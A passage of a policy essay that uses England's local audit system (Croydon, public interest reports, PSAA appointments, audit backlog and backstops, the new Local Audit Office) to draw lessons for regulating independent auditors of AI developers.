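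Grant Thornton had raised concerns about Croydon's low reserves in its ordinary audit work before 2020. In January 2019 Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, complained that local bodies were ignoring such warnings. He said at the launch of the NAO's *Local auditor reporting in England 2018* that if people asked where the auditors had been, the answer would be that "they did the job, but you weren't listening". According to Local Government Lawyer, the NAO also noted that a critical audit opinion has "no direct consequence" for the body that receives it.

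That is a fair defence of the auditors' diligence, but it does less to justify their timing. The full council must debate a public interest report within a month, so if Grant Thornton had issued one in 2019, Croydon's councillors would have had to discuss their reserves in public before they set the 2020/21 budget. They might still have done nothing, but the auditor had the power to force that discussion and used it only when the council was three weeks from insolvency.

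### Few public interest reports

Auditors issued only three public interest reports and seven formal recommendations between April 2015 and January 2019, according to the National Audit Office (2019). Two more reports followed in 2020 and another in January 2021. Dossett, a partner at Grant Thornton, pointed out in *What can be learnt from the recent Public Interest Reports?* that these were the first in local government since 2016. For the 2023/24 audits, PSAA counted two reports and 12 formal recommendations across about 460 audits.

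A low number of reports could mean that most councils behave well, or that auditors get results by threatening to report. The 29 reports that American auditors made under section 10A are ambiguous in the same way. But in December 2025 a minister asked the audit firms to issue public interest reports where appropriate, according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025), which suggests she thought they were not already doing so. An auditor that writes such a report faces much extra work and probably a dispute with the council's lawyers, and the Act does not penalise it for not writing one.

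### Central appointment and low fees

Councils may appoint their own auditors, but about 99% of those eligible have Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) appoint them for the five years from 2023/24. PSAA also sets and charges the fees and oversees the firms' work, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*. Croydon therefore couldn't threaten to replace Grant Thornton or cut its fees. So q, the added chance of losing the client by reporting a problem, is close to zero in the formula for when an auditor gains by concealing one.

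This protected auditors from individual councils, but not from councils as a group. The Local Government Association, the councils' membership body, set up PSAA as a nonprofit company, and councils want cheap audits. The equivalent for AI would be an appointing body set up by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association.

The Audit Commission, a public body, appointed councils' auditors until the government closed it in 2015. When Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) first tendered for auditors, in 2017, price counted for half of each bid's score. Five firms won contracts, and the standard fees for 2018/19 fell by 23%. The Redmond Review, which the former local government ombudsman Tony Redmond carried out for the government, concluded in 2020 that fees were at least 25% below what a proper audit required.

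In the next tender, in 2022, price counted for only a fifth of the score. KPMG came back and two smaller firms joined, but Deloitte and BDO no longer had contracts. PSAA had to raise total fees for 2023/24 by about 151%. Grant Thornton now had more than a third of the work, which would have made it very hard to replace.

### The backlog

The table shows the share of audits that firms finished by the official deadline. The figures for the first four years come from the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting* (2023) and its press notice. The last figure comes from Eichler (2026), *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*. The government moved the deadline several times, so the years aren't perfectly comparable.

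| Accounts for | Deadline | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | September 2016 | 97% |
| 2019/20 | November 2020 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021/22 | November 2022 | 12% |
| 2022/23 | September 2023 | 1% |

By the end of November 2022, auditors had 632 audit opinions outstanding, according to the National Audit Office. An auditor still working on accounts from two years ago can easily miss what a council is doing now. The backlog also weakened the checks on auditors, because regulators suspended routine inspections.

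In autumn 2024 the government introduced "backstops", statutory dates by which councils must publish audited accounts whether or not the auditor has finished. An auditor that lacks evidence by then issues a disclaimed opinion, meaning it can't say whether the accounts are right. Local bodies published 84% of opinions by the first backstop, in December 2024, 87% by the second, in February 2025, and over 91% by the third, in February 2026. But about 45% of bodies received a disclaimed opinion at the third backstop, according to the local government minister McGovern (2026) in *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop*.

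PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026) shows similar results for the audits PSAA arranges. Auditors issued 183 clean opinions and disclaimed 188 because they had run out of time. They qualified another 43 for the same reason, meaning that they could vouch for only part of the accounts. These gaps also affect the next year's audit, because the auditor can't fully trust opening figures carried over from accounts that weren't fully audited. Eichler's *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps* (2026) reports that gaps in local audit also led the NAO to disclaim its opinion on the whole public sector's accounts for 2024/25, the third year running.

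The backstops restored on-time publication much faster than they restored real audits. A regulator that judged AI auditors by whether they reported on time would risk the same result.

### Why the system broke down

Redmond blamed low fees, a fragile market and the lack of a single body in charge. The National Audit Office (NAO) added in its 2023 report that the government had shortened the timetable from 2017/18, and that the pandemic had disrupted both accounts and audits. In July 2026, the NAO's *MHCLG advances devolution plans with expansion of Strategic Authorities* cited limited market capacity and the need to audit increasingly complex accounts to higher standards.

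The decline began before the pandemic, with auditors missing the July 2019 deadline for more than 40% of the 2018/19 accounts. That was the second year of the shorter timetable and the first of the cheaper contracts, so it is hard to separate their effects. Regulators also pressed auditors to test valuations more thoroughly after the construction firm Carillion collapsed in 2018, and council auditors spent more time on the value of roads, schools and pension funds. Few residents would have thought this more important than checking whether the council was about to run out of money.

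Central appointment itself is not among these causes. Redmond wanted a new public body to take over the appointments, so he evidently still thought someone other than the council should make them. A powerful central buyer pushed down the price while regulators demanded more work and ministers allowed less time for it. That combination was the mistake, because firms were free to leave and some did.

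### The Local Audit Office

The government rejected Redmond's proposal for a new body in December 2020. A later government announced one in December 2024, and Parliament created it through the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026. The Local Audit Office opened on 1 December 2026. According to Eichler, it will appoint and oversee auditors and set their standards, taking on its full responsibilities in stages until April 2027. Ministers can already ask it to examine authorities that are persistently late with their accounts or produce inadequate ones, and a summary of its findings will be public.

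PSAA's annual report records that it has extended the firms' contracts to cover the 2028/29 and 2029/30 audits, so the firms won't change quickly. The new office's chair, Bill Butler, also chairs PSAA, which will hand over its appointing role in 2027. PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026) mentions agreed arrangements to keep the two organisations independent of each other. Ministers also want to allow a public body to carry out some audits, according to the government's guidance on *Local audit reform*.

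The next backstop, for the 2025/26 accounts, is 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the new office has improved anything.

### What would work for AI developers

The Act's rights of access would suit AI audits well if the penalties for obstruction were much larger. The rule that the full council must respond within a month would also suit them. An AI law could require a developer's board to consider a serious finding within the same period and send its decision to the regulator. But councillors have to face voters, whereas a developer's directors may have shareholders who would prefer to keep the finding quiet. The government can also send commissioners to take over decisions at a failing council, as it did in Nottingham in 2024. An AI regulator would need comparable powers over a developer that ignored its auditor.

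A law for AI auditors should leave out the discretion over reporting, at least for serious dangers. For less serious matters, where the auditor needs some discretion, the law could require it to send the regulator its reasons whenever it considers making a report and decides not to. Calder would then have to justify in writing its decision not to report tickets 42 and 43, and the regulator could compare its reasons with what a later auditor found.

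Publication is harder for AI audits, because the findings could help an attacker, which a report on a council's finances seldom does. Residents' right to object depends on being able to read the council's invoices. The public can't read a developer's logs, so the developer's own staff are best placed to object. An AI law could require the auditor to answer their concerns within, say, 30 days, and to have enough people to meet the deadline.

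Councils also have decades of shared accounting rules, so an auditor that knows one council's books can learn another's fairly quickly. AI auditors have far fewer clients, each with its own systems, and no settled standard for a good audit. A regulator will therefore find it harder to estimate what an audit should cost, and will be more likely to set the fee too low. If a proper audit of Northgate costs Calder $5 million and the regulator pays 25% less, Calder must lose $1.25 million, skip some of the work or leave. The regulator should collect records of the hours auditors spend and revise fees every year. It should also bring in new requirements only as fast as auditors can hire people to meet them.

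An AI law also needs to say what happens when an auditor disclaims an opinion because it can't reach a conclusion. A disclaimed audit should not count as compliance, or as evidence of care in a lawsuit. The regulator should find out whether the developer withheld evidence or the auditor ran out of time. Withheld evidence calls for an order against the developer, while a lack of time calls for more money or a second team. Meanwhile, the regulator could restrict the developer's riskiest new models until the audit is finished. England's disclaimed opinions had no such effect, and once nearly half of councils had one, residents could learn very little about their own council from a disclaimer.
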